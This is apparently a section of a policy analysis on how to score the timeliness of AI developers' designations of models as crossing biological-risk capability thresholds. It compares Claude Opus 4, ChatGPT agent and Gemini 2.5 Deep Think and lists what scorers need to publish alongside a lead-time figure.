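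Counting every later designated model as a new case is a worse idea. Anthropic kept its stronger safeguards on Opus 4.1, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High. If Opus 4 was the first to cross, its lead time is zero but Opus 4.1's is −75 days, because Anthropic designated it 75 days after the crossing. Likewise, GPT-5's is −21 days if ChatGPT agent was the first to cross. Adding both cases lowers every average. A developer's designations would look later each time it applied the right safeguards to a new model, and it could improve its record by removing them.

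### What the same lead time can hide

If each of the three designated models was its company's first to cross the capability threshold, every company's lead time would be zero. The designations would still differ in how well the evidence supported them and how much they protected the public.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change since the last rule-out | Uplift rose from 1.53× to 2.53× | Better at finding and comparing sources, otherwise similar to o3 | Higher scores on every reported question set, but no published figure for uplift |
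| Safeguards at release | In place, with known gaps | In place, with several imperfect layers | In place, with no published success rates |
| Could an earlier model have been as capable? | Unlikely | Plausible | Unlikely |
| Later finding | None, and the model is retired | None | Below the threshold |

Anthropic had the clearest reason to treat its new model, Opus 4, differently from the model before it. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the danger because of Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" on key tests. It had already prepared the safeguards, so it might have applied them to Opus 4 anyway, but outsiders can see a large change in the measurement that came closest to the threshold.

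The change at OpenAI was harder to see. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a news report from the week of the launch, noted that the agent seemed to pose more risk than earlier models on some safety tests. It did no better than o3 on others. OpenAI places the agent in the same family as o3. If the agent's danger came from its added tools, a novice who paid for deep research and o3 separately may have had most of the same help months earlier.

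This also makes it hard to say what crossed the threshold. A determined user can combine a cleared model with a cleared tool, and if the combination crosses the threshold, neither release date would be the crossing date. OpenAI's designation of the agent covered the combination, but the table of possible lead times leaves it out because it treats each release as a separate candidate.

Google's evidence is the hardest to check. Outsiders can see that Deep Think answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they have to trust Google's judgment of how much more it would have helped an attacker.

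The safeguards are hard to compare because each company tested and described its own. Anthropic intended its classifiers only to stop attackers from getting long chains of weapons help through universal jailbreaks, not to block one-off jailbreaks or single facts that anyone could look up. Google said little about how well its filters worked, but Google DeepMind reported that its protection of the model's weights already met the security level its framework required for this threshold.

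OpenAI was less clear about its protections against theft. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post about the agent's tests and safeguards, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls that its framework requires for a High model. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved the claim if OpenAI had made it. A lead time of zero therefore means a little less for OpenAI, since nobody outside the company could confirm that all the required protections began on the designation date.

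Of the three, only Google reached a later finding about its designated model. Anthropic still described the Opus 4 decision as a precaution when it later looked back on it.

A scoring system can easily penalize Google for investigating its own designation. When the company cleared Deep Think, it showed that the designation was probably a false alarm, while the other two designations still have a range of possible lead times that includes zero. Scorers could avoid this by recording how long each designation has gone without a finding and treating a long delay as a fault in itself. Google's finding would deserve more credit if the company published the analysis behind it.

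If the three were ranked by how well the evidence supports a timely designation, Opus 4 would come first because of the measured jump in uplift, and ChatGPT agent last because o3 was so similar. Deep Think is difficult to place. Google was probably cautious and not late, but an early designation of a model below the threshold shows only that the test was sensitive. The averages give a very different order. In the late column, Google looks best and the other two are almost equal, but only because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro more recently.

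### What to publish with a lead time

A single figure for lead time is usable only if readers can see how the scorer chose the crossing date. Anyone who publishes one should give the following facts with it:

- **The wording of the threshold on the day of the designation.** Google changed its definition within two months, and Anthropic replaced its threshold the following year. If a later finding uses different wording, the scorer should say whether a model could meet one definition and miss the other.
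- **The developer's exact claim.** "Has reached", "cannot rule out" and "may be approaching" are different findings. Google used the weakest of these for Argon in 2026, so Argon's release does not supply a confirmed crossing date for Deep Think's lead time.
- **Every possible value, including the open ends.** For Opus 4, these are −87 days or lower, zero, and +75 days or higher. If the scorer combines them, the probabilities should appear next to the result, with the name of whoever chose them.
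- **The dating rule.** Readers need to know whether the crossing date is the day of general availability, a preview or first internal use. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the choice between the first two is worth about 85 days.
- **The last model the developer cleared, and how both models did on the same test.** If the developer revised the test in between, as Deloitte did with Anthropic's scoring rubric, the old model needs a new score. The scorer should also say what result would have led to a different decision. The blogger thezvi observes that developers increasingly run many tests and then judge the overall picture, which works only if they follow the spirit of their own rules.
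- **Notice, counted from a named statement.** For OpenAI, the difference between a general warning in February and a more specific one in June is 113 days.
- **The time window for a false alarm.** The scorer should choose it before looking at later models. Opus 4 had no confirmed successor across the threshold by Anthropic's next comprehensive assessment, but a window of two years would still be open.
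- **Which safeguards worked on the designation date, and who tested them.** NTI praised OpenAI for combining a detailed system card with extensive outside testing. A developer's own statement that its safeguards were ready is weaker evidence.
- **Any later finding, with its date and the evidence for it.** If there is none, the scorer should say whether outsiders can still test the designated model and the one before it. For Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they would need Anthropic's help, because it has retired both.
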